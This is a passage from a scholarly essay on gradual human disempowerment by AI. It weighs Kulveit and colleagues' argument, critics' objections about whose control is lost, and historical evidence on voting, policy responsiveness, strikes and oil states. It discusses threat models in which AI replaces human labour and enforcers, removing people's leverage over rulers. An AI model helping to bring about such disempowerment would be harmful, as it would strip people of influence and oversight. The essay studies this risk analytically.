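The footnote addresses the charge that the paper calls the present order fair, but not the question of whose wants that order satisfies. A plantation economy could serve planters and cotton merchants very well, and it would count as fairly well aligned under an account of "what humans want" that does not distinguish planters and merchants from enslaved people.

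Kulveit and colleagues are similarly vague about the past. They acknowledge that people have lost their property and rights and suffered genocide, but add that in all these cases the systems still relied on humans, which left humans with some influence. But a state that commits genocide relies on its soldiers and officials, not on its victims. Kulveit and colleagues come close to recognising this when they write that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it draws its security forces. If rulers recruit police from one ethnic group to control another, this restraint protects the recruits' relatives but does little for the people they police.

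Kulveit and colleagues even compare humanity's possible future to the present position of marginalised peoples. They write that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. Human culture as a whole might one day hold a similar position beside a culture that AI systems make. A critic could fairly reply that some people already live with the loss that Kulveit and colleagues ask everyone to fear. Those people could still lose more, because if AI systems pushed all human culture to the margins, Indigenous artists would have only a small place within a marginal culture.

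Some of the language in these warnings therefore presupposes that humanity has control, but Kulveit and colleagues' central argument, which is about influence and dependence, does not.

### Control in unequal groups

The objection to saying that humanity has control depends on the premise that a collective has control only if its members generally share in it. That premise is false if control is, as Chin and colleagues define it, the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a large corporation, which pursues its goals through a hierarchy with a board and a chief executive at the top. The corporation can be in control of its business even though its cleaners may have no say in its strategy.

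The corporation is an easier case than a slave ship because its cleaners can resign. A slave ship's captain and crew may bring it to port as planned, but nobody would say that everyone aboard controlled the voyage, since the crew also controlled the people in chains. Whether a very unequal group can be in control therefore depends partly on whether its least powerful people are members of the group or merely subject to it. According to Mills, colonised peoples were at best partial members of the political communities that ruled them.

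Chin and colleagues treat control as belonging to someone in particular, so their definition can accommodate this complaint. They cite the journalist Karen Hao, who argues that AI companies profit from invisible labour in poorer countries, such as the work of Kenyans who labelled toxic data for OpenAI. Chin and colleagues say that the communities who supply this labour are arguably losing control, which implies that these communities had some control to begin with.

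The objection depends on how widely control must be shared for a collective to have it. If members must share control equally, no country, trade union or family has ever controlled anything. If each member needs only some share, humanity has lacked control only if marginalised groups have had no share at all, which is a much bolder historical claim than that they have had less. The word "generally" leaves the standard unclear, so the objection seems to need only a weak requirement for collective control and a modest claim about history, when at least one of them must be strong.

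A defender of the objection could drop the claim about collectives and say only that people cannot lose control they never had. The tenants in the village would then be right that the landlord's loss was not theirs, but they might still lose something else. The landlord had a reason to keep their fields watered while he needed them to dig and repair the channels, and a company with digging machines has no such reason. The tenants also would not gain the control the landlord lost. As Chin and colleagues point out, control is not always zero-sum, and several parties can lose it at once.

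### The motives behind a warning

Ali's reading is mainly about why people warn of existential risk. Even if he is right about their motives, the warnings could be true. The landlord might warn his tenants about the company only because he fears for his own position, but the company may still be about to cut off their water.

Ali's evidence for the motive is indirect. He points out that the people who expect AI to transform the world are mostly white, male and Western. He also traces their ideas through Christian thought about the end of the world, from the twelfth-century abbot Joachim of Fiore through Columbus. This history can explain where the ideas came from, but it cannot show that people hold them today in order to preserve white dominance. In his earlier work, Ali claimed only that White Crisis contributes to these movements, not that it causes them.

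His reading also fits Kulveit and colleagues less well than some other targets, because he writes largely about people who hope to merge with machines or leave the body behind, whereas they want to keep people from becoming unnecessary. Their argument concerns taxes, labour and competition, and others can check it without knowing who made it. For example, they argue that governments with large oil revenues tend to be less responsive to their citizens, which can be checked against the history of those countries regardless of the researchers' race.

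A suspect motive is still a good reason to check what a warning leaves out and who would be in charge under its remedies. A warning can also contain contested ideals, whatever its author's motives. Bostrom, for example, defines existential risk in terms of productivity and control over nature. Kulveit and colleagues draw on similar ideas when they describe disempowerment as an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. But they can argue without those ideas that people might become unable to feed themselves, which would be bad on almost any view of the future.

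### No influence, less influence or the wrong priorities

The strong form of the objection holds that marginalised groups have had no influence at all. If that were true, they would have none to lose to AI, and only those who held control would lose it. But this form is easy to refute, because one successful strike or revolt by a group shows that it had some influence.

Ali's own account counts against the strong form. White Crisis arises because non-white people contest white dominance, and people without any influence could hardly provoke a crisis. Ali ends his 2024 essay with the holy war against thinking machines from the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He expects the wretched of the earth to fight back similarly, so he evidently thinks they have some power to resist.

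The weak form of the objection holds that marginalised groups have had much less influence than others. If so, the statement that humanity would lose influence could be true but misleading unless it adds that some people have far more to lose. This does not show that a small share matters less to those who hold it. A tenant whose only influence over his landlord comes from his labour may suffer more from losing that influence than the landlord would from losing much more.

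Other critics object to researchers' priorities, arguing that they neglect the harm marginalised groups suffer now. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark said that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was extinct, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro object to both remarks. Someone could reject that ranking and still accept every step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, or could think that marginalised groups have no influence and still put extinction first, since those groups would die too. Silva and Oduro's count of papers bears mainly on this claim about priorities.

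### The view that nobody was ever in control

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee (2021), an engineer for four decades, takes the different view that nobody has ever been in control. Like Ali, he asks who "we" are. He finds it absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything, and he wonders whether the word refers to engineers in Silicon Valley, investors on Wall Street or politicians. But he does not conclude that these elites are in control.

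Lee argues that people are not losing control of technology, because they never had it. In his view, technology develops more like an evolving species than a designer's plan. Engineers introduce variations, but which ones spread depends largely on tools, users and the wider culture. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who observed that boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats. Bad boats sank before anyone could copy them, so in a sense the sea selected the designs. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

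Critics who speak for marginalised groups conclude that the people who held control would lose it, so they cannot also accept Lee's view that nobody held it.

Chin and colleagues mention Lee's essay, but they mainly reply to a similar view held by Watson and Brezovec (2025), that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that people are in control, "imperfectly, but meaningfully", if they can intervene in ways that reliably bring about the results they want. The same reply applies to Lee, who accepts that people can nudge technology with incentives, penalties and education, much as gentle pushes can turn a supertanker. How well the reply works against Lee depends on how reliably these nudges produce the results people want.

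Even if people can do no more than nudge, it matters who does the nudging. Lee holds Facebook's users partly responsible for its design, along with its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, because the design might have been different if users had been happy to pay. But Zuckerberg could change the site for all of them, while a single user's willingness to pay would have changed very little.

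## How unequally people have held influence

The objection's third premise, that marginalised groups have not shared in control, is largely a claim about history. Testing it requires distinguishing formal influence from effective influence. People have formal influence if the rules give them a vote, an office or property of their own. They have effective influence to the extent that their wishes bring about the outcomes they want. A citizen can vote all her life without affecting any law, and a king's favourite may decide who becomes a minister without holding any office.

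### Votes, property and independence

Until well into the twentieth century, most people in the world, including most men, could not vote. In Britain, about two in five men still could not vote in 1914.

Women waited longer than men for the vote almost everywhere. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women, including Māori women, vote in national elections, but no woman could stand for parliament there until 1919. Finland granted both rights in 1906. Britain gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property test in 1918, and to all women on the same terms as men in 1928. American women won a constitutional right to vote in 1920, and French women gained the vote in 1944. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. Married women also had fewer property rights. An English wife's earnings and most of her belongings went to her husband until Parliament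 changed the law in 1870 and 1882.

Colonial rule kept both men and women from governing. According to the United Nations, about 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in dependent territories in 1945, and fewer than two million do now. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, seventeen African countries in 1960, and Angola and Mozambique in 1975. Independence gave these peoples their own governments, though they could not always vote them out.

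A person could belong to an excluded group and still help rule another group. In 1902, Australia gave white women the vote in federal elections through an Act that shut out most Aboriginal people. Until that changed in 1962, white women helped elect governments that ruled Aboriginal men, most of whom could not vote in those elections.

Black Americans gained the vote, lost it and won it back. During Reconstruction, the years after the Civil War, about 2,000 Black men held public office, including two US senators. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote by race. From 1890, Southern states drove Black voters off the rolls anyway, with poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices that white officials applied as they pleased. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. The South had no Black members of Congress between 1901 and 1973.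 After Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, the share of eligible Black Mississippians registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years.

Keeping Black Southerners from voting affected federal law. The House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching in 1922, but Southern senators, who answered to an almost entirely white electorate, blocked it and later versions. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

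Gaining the vote also seems to have mattered. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Grant Miller, 2008) compared states that gave women the vote at different dates, and found that local spending on public health rose soon afterwards and child deaths fell by 8 to 15%. *Valuing the Vote* (Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington, 2014) found that after the Voting Rights Act ended literacy tests, Southern states sent more money to counties with larger Black populations. Other changes in the same years could explain part of either result, but both suggest that formal influence often brings some effective influence.

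Some groups had the vote much earlier than the usual dates imply. From 1776, New Jersey let women and free Black people vote if they owned enough property, though in practice the women were mostly widowed or single. Its legislature restricted the vote to white men in 1807. In the Cape Colony, men of any race could vote from 1853 if they met a property or income test. South Africa's parliament took Black men off the common roll in 1936, and Black South Africans did not vote in a national election on equal terms until 1994. These groups therefore had a share of control, however small, before they lost the vote.

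### Formal influence today

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates the world's political systems with the help of several thousand experts. Its latest survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, as living in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures effectively restrain the government. Its best estimate is 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but enough countries are close to the dividing line that the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

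The number of people counted as living in autocracies depends heavily on where the line between democracy and autocracy falls. Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall. But people in a country classified as an autocracy can still have some say in how it is governed. Indians still vote in contested elections, and in 2024 they deprived the governing party of its majority.

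These figures also complicate the objection because whether someone has a free vote depends less on sex or race than it did in 1900. A woman in Denmark can vote in free elections, while autocracy denies formal influence to hundreds of millions of men, such as those from China's ethnic majority, who would not usually be considered marginalised in their own country.

Men still hold most parliamentary seats and cabinet posts. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Women's representation in parliament sees sluggish gains* (2026), women held 27.5% of seats in national parliaments on 1 January 2026, up from 27.2% a year earlier. The share was 11.3% in 1995. At last year's pace, women would reach half the seats in about 75 years. Women hold 22.4% of cabinet posts, and 101 countries have never had a woman leader, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Only 1 in 7 countries is led by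 a woman* (2026).

Members of a parliament have little influence if the parliament itself has little power. At the end of 2025, the lower or single chambers with the largest shares of women were those of Rwanda, Cuba and Nicaragua, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. Nord and colleagues classify Cuba as a closed autocracy and put Nicaragua among the least democratic countries in the world. Women hold more than half the seats in the Cuban and Nicaraguan parliaments, but those parliaments decide rather little.

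### Whether American policy follows public opinion

Measuring effective influence is much harder than counting votes and seats. The American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known attempt in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. They estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution, whom they called average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used as a proxy for economic elites. They also scored how far organised interest groups favoured each change, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

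In its simplest form, the relationship they were looking for is

$$\text{Policy} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{Preferences} + e$$

Here β measures how much the chance of adoption rises as a group's support rises, α is a baseline that does not depend on support, and *e* covers everything else. If β is zero, a change is equally likely to pass whether the group supports or opposes it. Gilens and Page first estimated β for each group separately, then put all three groups in one equation.

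| Whose preferences | Estimated effect alone | Estimated effect with the other two included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' support seems to matter a good deal when considered alone, but its estimated effect almost disappears once the equation also includes elites and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no influence of their own, and get what they want mainly when elites or organised interests want it too. If that is true even of people with middling incomes in a rich democracy, the objection's third premise looks much stronger.

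### What survives of the near-zero estimate

The estimate depends on telling the wishes of the middle apart from those of the affluent, which is hard because the two are so similar. The two groups' support for the 1,779 changes correlates at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, or at 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to count how often each group got its way. Majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on 89.6% of the proposed changes. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, or 53% against 47%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The affluent did better at getting new policies adopted. Changes that the affluent wanted and the middle did not passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for the reverse. Not all of the affluent's wins were conservative.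 For example, a majority of them wanted wider access to the abortion pill RU-486, most people on middle incomes did not, and the policy changed.

A match between a group's wishes and government policy does not prove that the group has influence. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, found that even where the middle and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. That is reassuring about outcomes, but it doesn't show who caused them. Gilens drew this distinction in his reply, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*. A group without influence may still get the policies it wants, and it will notice its lack of influence only if those who control policy change course.

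Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tested whether the method could have missed real influence. He generated artificial data with the same correlations as the original data, using effects he had chosen, and checked whether the analysis recovered them. When he set the effect for average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that of elites, the method still estimated it at practically zero in over 20% of trials. This error disappeared when the two groups' preferences were less similar. The test shows that the near-zero estimate is unreliable. But Bashir also calculated that a true effect of 0.03 was about two and a half times as likely as one of 0.41 to produce the published result, so a near-zero effect remains more probable than a substantial one.

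Bashir also doubted that elites dominate. The US government adopted 47% of the changes that at least four in five average citizens favoured, and 52% of those that at least four in five elites favoured. The full equation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in policy outcomes.

A more recent criticism concerns another method, which Gilens used in earlier work and others have copied. To separate the groups, he looked only at policy changes that one income group supported by at least 10 percentage points more than another, and again found that policy barely responded to the poor. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, traces that result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two datasets disappears in the combined data.

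For example, suppose that proposed changes fall into two sets of the same size. Among changes the affluent like more than the poor do, 40% pass when 30% of the poor are in favour, and 50% pass when half of them are. Among changes the poor like more, 30% pass when half the poor are in favour, and 40% pass when 70% are. In both sets, more support among the poor raises the chance of passing. But if an analyst pools the sets, the pass rate is 40% at every level of support, and the poor seem to have no effect.

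Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal effects on policy. The usual method gave typical estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's estimates from real data, 0.02 and 0.46. After Enns allowed for the difference between the two sets of policies, the estimates from the real data were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He does not take this as proof of equal influence. His simulations indicate that the data can show that policy responds to the public as a whole, but not how influence is divided between income groups.

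The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much this changes. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), an exchange with Enns, he pointed out that a policy change is still more likely to become law when the affluent like it more than the poor do. Enns doubts that this counts as an advantage, since it holds even for laws that most affluent people oppose. His doubt is fair as far as the affluent go, but the pattern is still bad for the poor. At any given level of support among them, a change was less likely to become law when the affluent supported it less.

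The simple counts are also worse for the poor than for middle-income people. Branham and colleagues found 70 changes that a majority of the poor favoured and majorities of both other groups opposed. Of these, 13 (19%) passed, which is no better than the 24% for changes that no group favoured. When only the affluent were in favour, 38.5% passed.

None of this work measures the influence of the very rich. Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gelman and Enns agree that billionaires probably have far more influence than such a family, but surveys of the general public include too few billionaires to measure how much more.

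### Race, sex and policy

Research on women's influence has followed the same course. Using Gilens's data, Kopkin and Roberts (2023) found essentially no relationship between women's preferences and policy where the sexes differed, and Mathisen (2024) found a negative one, meaning that policy tended to go against what women wanted. Enns shows that Simpson's paradox can produce both results. He also cites earlier work that found women were represented about as well as men. More American women than men voted after 1981, so it would be strange if politicians had ignored them entirely. That reasoning doesn't apply to earlier generations of women who lacked the vote, and no survey recorded what those women wanted.

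*Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in U.S. Lawmaking* (Markarian, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study on race. It compared what racial groups wanted with what the federal government did between 2006 and 2022. Markarian told Grossmann (2026), in *Which groups win policy under each party?*, that the gaps between groups were small over the whole period. When Republicans held the presidency or the Senate, however, white Americans got their way much more often than Black, Latino or Asian Americans. Under Democrats, Black Americans had a slight advantage. Democrats governed for more of the period, so the small gains under them offset the large losses under Republicans.

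Party loyalty accounts for the advantage under Democrats and for much but not all of the gap under Republicans. The study also found that Black Americans' senators voted against their wishes more often in states with larger Black populations. White racial resentment, as measured in surveys, explained this pattern better than the size of the Black population did.

Gilens's distinction applies here too. Black Americans may do better under Democrats because their votes helped elect those Democrats, or because they happen to want what other Democratic voters want. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it covers only about a hundred policies. It also includes only policies that Congress was considering and that the survey's designers chose to ask about, which leaves out proposals that no powerful person would entertain. Groups that cannot get their demands onto the agenda will therefore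 look better represented in such studies than they are.

### Peoples who governed themselves

Studies of American voters provide little evidence about peoples conquered by outside empires. Many of these peoples had governed themselves before they were conquered, so it is also wrong, for a different reason, to say they never had influence.

The Haudenosaunee Confederacy, which the French called the Iroquois, is a well-documented example of shared influence. The Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca nations formed it in what is now New York State before Europeans reached them, though scholars' dates differ by centuries. The Tuscarora joined in about 1722. By tradition, the Grand Council has fifty chiefs. The Mohawk and Seneca chiefs discuss a question first and pass it to the Oneida and Cayuga. If the two sides agree, the Onondaga chiefs confirm the decision. If not, the Onondaga send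 the question back. The council works by consensus, so no nation can outvote another.

Haudenosaunee chiefs are men chosen by women. People belong to their mother's clan, and a senior woman, the clan mother, selects a man for a vacant title in consultation with the clan. She watches his conduct and can remove him if he ignores her warnings. This is formal influence, because her office gives her authority over who governs. Women also controlled the fields and the stored food, so a war party that wanted provisions needed their cooperation. In 1893 Matilda Joslyn Gage, a campaigner for women's suffrage in New York, faced a court case for registering to vote in a local school election. The same year, the Mohawk adopted her into their Wolf Clan.

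Self-governing peoples could still be unequal, and some used their power to ruin others. Haudenosaunee warriors broke up the neighbouring Wendat confederacy in 1649 and took captives, adopting some and keeping others in servitude. Inca rulers took labour from the peoples they conquered, and the Asante of West Africa held slaves. Colonisers often replaced one unequal order with another, but now outsiders were at the top, and even the old rulers had to answer to them.

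The Haudenosaunee lost most of their power within a lifetime. In 1779, during the American War of Independence, George Washington's troops burned about forty of their towns and the crops. The Haudenosaunee then lost most of their territory in New York through treaties and land deals. Many moved to the Grand River in what is now Ontario, where a council of chiefs governed until 1924. That year, the Canadian government replaced it with an elected council. This deprived Haudenosaunee women of their recognised say in who governed, because they could not vote for the new council until 1951. The clan mothers kept appointing chiefs, and the Grand Council still meets, but neither has regained its former authority.

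Colonized peoples had control of their societies, and settlers took it from them. Saying they never had it comes uncomfortably close to the settlers' claim, which Mills describes, that the land was empty. Because they once had control, the argument that only those who held power can lose it includes them, and they are among the few who know from experience what losing control of a society is like.

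The claim that people never had influence is truer of some individuals than of whole groups. A woman born into slavery in Mississippi in 1820 who died before emancipation had no vote, no property and no legal claim even to her own children, so she never had formal influence. Whether she had informal influence depends on what her owners needed from her and what she could refuse, and electoral rolls don't record either.

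The record therefore supports the weak form of the objection. Some marginalised groups had no formal influence for generations, but they did have it at other times. The objection needs a demanding standard of collective control, under which a country where half the adults could not vote did not control itself, however firmly its government ruled.

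## Influence without formal power: labour, refusal and revolt

People with no vote, office or property could still affect what their rulers, employers and husbands did, because those in power relied on their labour, taxes or obedience. Planters in Mississippi, for example, needed the work of the people they enslaved. The best reply to the objection that marginalised groups have no influence to lose starts from this dependence. AI could end it, and some of these groups would then lose what may be the only influence they have ever had.

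The reply depends on the claim that being needed gives people influence. It often has, but people have also enslaved others because they needed their labour.

### How being needed can give people influence

Suppose a landowner relies on a group of labourers to bring in his harvest, and they threaten to stay away. He can lose the crop, hire someone else, force them to work, or give them some of what they want. They gain from his dependence only if he prefers giving them something to the other three options. They may never have to carry out the threat, but he must believe they could act together and go without wages for longer than his crop can stand in the field.

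AI could make it cheaper to replace labourers. It could also make it easier to break a strike or put down a revolt, which has so far required people willing to do it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their police and armies, and that those humans can refuse orders.

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) applied similar reasoning to European states in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*. He compared their early rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. Kings needed men, weapons, food and money from their subjects to hold off rivals in war, but they could not afford enough soldiers and officials to take all of it by force. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which then limited what rulers could do.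 Tilly thought many former colonies developed differently because their armies got weapons and training from foreign powers, so their rulers never had to make such bargains with their subjects.

Tilly admitted that his essay contained few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". His account also offers the powerless less hope than it first appears to. He observed that popular resistance achieved far more when part of the ruling class joined it, as the English gentry did against Charles I. Rulers also did not bargain with everyone they taxed. According to *Millennium of European State Formation*, a review of Tilly's later work, rulers of large farming regions with little money in circulation could tax them only by coercion.

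Even a revolt that was likely to fail could bring relief, however. *No Taxation without Administration* models a Crown that does not know how much its subjects can pay. If they rebel when they will probably lose, the Crown has good evidence that it is asking too much, so it may lower taxes even after crushing the revolt.

Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Tilly, argue that states extended schooling and political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Britain only partly fits this account. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, many of whom could not vote, Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21. But many of the women who had made the army's shells were under 30 and could not vote until 1928.

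Frances Fox Piven (2008), in *Can Power from Below Change the World?*, extended the idea from states to every kind of cooperation. Sociologists usually trace power to things people have, such as money, weapons and status. Piven proposed that people also have "interdependent power", which comes from what others need them to do. This would explain why people at the bottom sometimes win. A landlord has power over his tenants because he owns the fields, but he needs them to work the land. Even people without jobs have some of this power, because everyone else relies on them to keep the peace. In Argentina, unemployed workers blocked roads until the government gave them subsidies. People whom AI had put out of work could do the same, at least until the police had machines that could clear the roads.

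Piven acknowledges that people rarely use this power. To use it, they usually have to break rules that the powerful made to stop them, such as laws against leaving an employer or going on strike. They also have to recognise that their contribution matters, which is hard for a wife in a society that values her husband's wages above her housework. They need to organise, sometimes against the wishes of their family or church, and to survive while the cooperation they also depend on breaks down. Resistance can also get people killed. Fourteen farmers died in clashes south of Calcutta before the Indian authorities shelved a plan to build a petrochemical plant on their land.

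The political scientist James C. Scott described what people do when open defiance is too dangerous. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he spent about two years in a rice-growing village in Kedah, Malaysia. The poor there seldom protested, but they worked slowly, pilfered grain, underpaid the religious tax and pretended not to understand. Nobody had to organise these acts or admit to them, but Scott argued that enough of them could defeat a landlord's or a government's plans.

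Scott also saw machines reduce the need for the villagers' labour. In 1975 labourers in the region cut nearly all the rice by hand, and by 1980 combine harvesters cut about 80% of it. Groups of women who transplanted the seedlings hinted that they would not plant for farmers who hired the machines. The farmers threatened to bring in outsiders, and the boycott collapsed. Richer farmers, who no longer needed their poor neighbours at harvest, also had less reason to keep their goodwill with gifts of grain and invitations to feasts. This happened in one farming region, but the villagers lost the work first, then the ability to threaten anyone by refusing it, and then the favours, which is the order of events that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

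### What people withheld and what they won

In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), the sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois described the flight of enslaved people from plantations during the American Civil War as a "general strike". He estimated that it eventually involved half a million people. In May 1861, three men whom the Confederates had put to work on fortifications escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. Its commander refused to return them, arguing that he could seize property the enemy was using for war. Hundreds more soon followed.

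The people who fled stopped growing the South's food and digging its trenches, and many began working for the North. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, most from slave states. In 1864, Abraham Lincoln said that without Black soldiers the Union would have to give up the war within three weeks. He had declared enslaved people in rebel territory free in January 1863, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865. By then about four million people had gained their freedom.

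"Strike" is a loose word for this. Most enslaved people never reached Union lines, and those who did were not bargaining with their owners, who conceded nothing until an army defeated them. The fugitives had influence mainly because the Union also needed their labour. Before the war, the federal government had helped owners recapture people who fled. White Southerners later took back much of what Black Americans had won, but a review in *Logos* of Piven's book *Challenging Authority* notes that the constitutional amendments survived and proved invaluable to the civil rights movement.

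That movement won one of its first major victories in Montgomery, Alabama. On 1 December 1955, police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Four days later, the city's Black residents, who made up about three-quarters of the passengers, stopped riding the buses. They withheld their fares for 381 days, walking or using a car pool of about 300 vehicles instead. At first they asked only for politer drivers, Black drivers on mainly Black routes, and a rule that nobody had to give up a seat, not for an end to segregation.

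The bus company lost so much money that in April 1956 it announced it would stop enforcing segregation. The city went to court to make it continue. The company needed Black passengers, but the city commissioners answered to a mostly white electorate and could do without Black votes. The boycott therefore had much less effect on the city, even though the city, unlike the company, could grant what the protesters came to demand. Segregation on the buses ended only after four Black women sued and the Supreme Court upheld their victory in November 1956. The judges might have reached the same decision without a boycott.

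White families in Montgomery also depended on Black women. When the mayor asked white women to stop driving their maids and cooks to work, many ignored him because they wanted the housework done.

On 24 October 1975, an estimated 90% of Iceland's women refused to do their jobs, housework or childcare. The organisers called the protest a day off, which made it harder for employers to punish anyone who took part. About 25,000 women gathered in central Reykjavík, in a country of some 220,000 people. Schools, nurseries and fish factories closed or ran with few staff, and many fathers took their children to work.

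Icelandic women had been voting on the same terms as men since 1920, but when they went on strike in 1975 they held only three of the 60 seats in parliament. Parliament passed a sex equality law the next year. In 1980 Icelanders elected Vigdís Finnbogadóttir as president, and she later said the strike had made her victory possible. Women won nine seats in 1983. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the United Nations had declared 1975 International Women's Year and other countries were passing similar laws. One day without women's work cannot have cost Iceland much, and the strike probably did more by making both sexes notice how much work women did, which is one of Piven's conditions for using interdependent power.

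All three groups had advantages besides being needed for their work or money. An advancing army helped enslaved people, federal courts helped Montgomery's protesters, and Icelandic women could vote. So these cases are weak evidence of what people can achieve just by being needed. States that need their people less provide a different kind of evidence.

### Oil wealth and women's influence

A government funded by oil does not have to tax its citizens much, and it can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat oil states as an early example of what AI could do. *Oil, Islam, and Women* (Ross 2008) examines how oil affects women.

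Ross argues that oil exports raise the value of a country's currency, which makes imports cheaper and shrinks the local factories that compete with them. In many poorer countries, these factories employ many women, while builders and shopkeepers hire mostly men. Oil also raises men's wages and government payments to households, so families need a second income less. With fewer women in paid work, fewer of them meet, exchange information and organise. The government also has less economic reason to consider women's interests.

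Ross collected data on 169 countries from 1960 to 2002. He measured oil wealth as the value of a country's oil and gas, minus the cost of extracting them, per inhabitant. He first compared changes within each country:

$$Y_{i,t} - Y_{i,t-1} = \alpha_i + \beta\,(x_{i,t-1} - x_{i,t-2}) + e$$

*Y* is women's share of the workforce in country *i* and year *t*, and *x* is oil wealth, alongside other factors such as income. α allows each country its own trend, and *e* covers everything else. Ross found that β is negative, which means women's share tends to fall in the year after oil wealth rises. He then compared countries using averages for 1993 to 2002, and found that women in countries with more oil had a smaller share of jobs outside farming, fewer seats in parliament and fewer cabinet posts.

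After allowing for the higher incomes that oil brings, Ross found that an extra $1,280 of oil wealth per person went with a fall of about two percentage points in women's share of parliamentary seats (margin of error about 0.6 to 3.4 points). Women held 12.5% of seats in the average country, so a two-point fall would mean losing about one in six of their seats. The estimated effect shrank by nearly a third when Ross also accounted for how many women had jobs, which suggests that oil reduces women's representation partly through its effect on their employment.

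To see how this might happen, Ross compared three mostly Muslim countries in North Africa that France once ruled, using figures from 2002 and 2003.

| | Algeria | Morocco | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil wealth per person | $937 | $0 | $61 |
| Textile and clothing exports per person | $0.09 | $94 | $287 |
| Women's share of jobs outside farming | about 12% | 33.5% | not available |
| Women's share of seats in parliament | 6.2% | 10.8% | 22.8% |

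Morocco began promoting textile exports in 1969 to create jobs for men, but the factories hired unmarried women because they could pay women less. Between 1970 and 1984, the number of women's organisations rose from five to 32. In the early 1990s, a coalition of women's groups and unions collected more than a million signatures for family law reform, and the king granted part of what they asked for.

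Several critics think Ross underestimates culture. Good Authority's *Oil, Islam, and Women Revisited* reports that Pippa Norris, and separately Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel, used international opinion surveys to argue that Islam, not oil, is associated with less support for equality between the sexes. Groh and Rothschild (2012), in *Oil, Islam, Women, and Geography*, re-examined Ross's data and concluded that they did not justify blaming oil instead of Islam. They favoured an explanation based on the "deep cultural history" of the Arabian Peninsula. Ross (2012), in *What's So Special about the Arabian Peninsula?*, replied that they had not identified what sets the peninsula apart from the rest of the Middle East, other than its extraordinary oil wealth.

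Others point to institutions. Using the same data, Kang (2009), in *Studying Oil, Islam, and Women as if Political Institutions Mattered*, showed that quotas for women offset the effect of oil on their representation, in Muslim and non-Muslim countries alike. Ross (2009), in *Does Oil Wealth Hurt Women?*, accepted many of Kang's points but sharply disagreed with Norris. *The Gendered Resource Curse* offers another political explanation, in which oil-rich autocrats restrict women to please elites who value ideological loyalty. If that is right, these rulers still depended on elites despite their oil wealth, and women lost freedoms as a result.

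Later research supports part of Ross's case. In *Oil and Women*, Mavisakalyan and Tarverdi used the amount of oil naturally present in each country to separate the effect of oil from other possible causes. They found that oil production reduces women's share of the workforce and of political posts. But they also found that women gained jobs in services while losing them in industry, and that the link with women's employment was no longer statistically significant when they measured oil as a share of the economy. *Patriarchy, pandemics, and the gendered resource curse thesis* (2024), which draws on petroleum geology, also finds that oil wealth lowers the share of women in parliament. However, researchers writing on an LSE blog found that major oil discoveries in the south-western United States between 1910 and 1940 did not reduce women's employment there.

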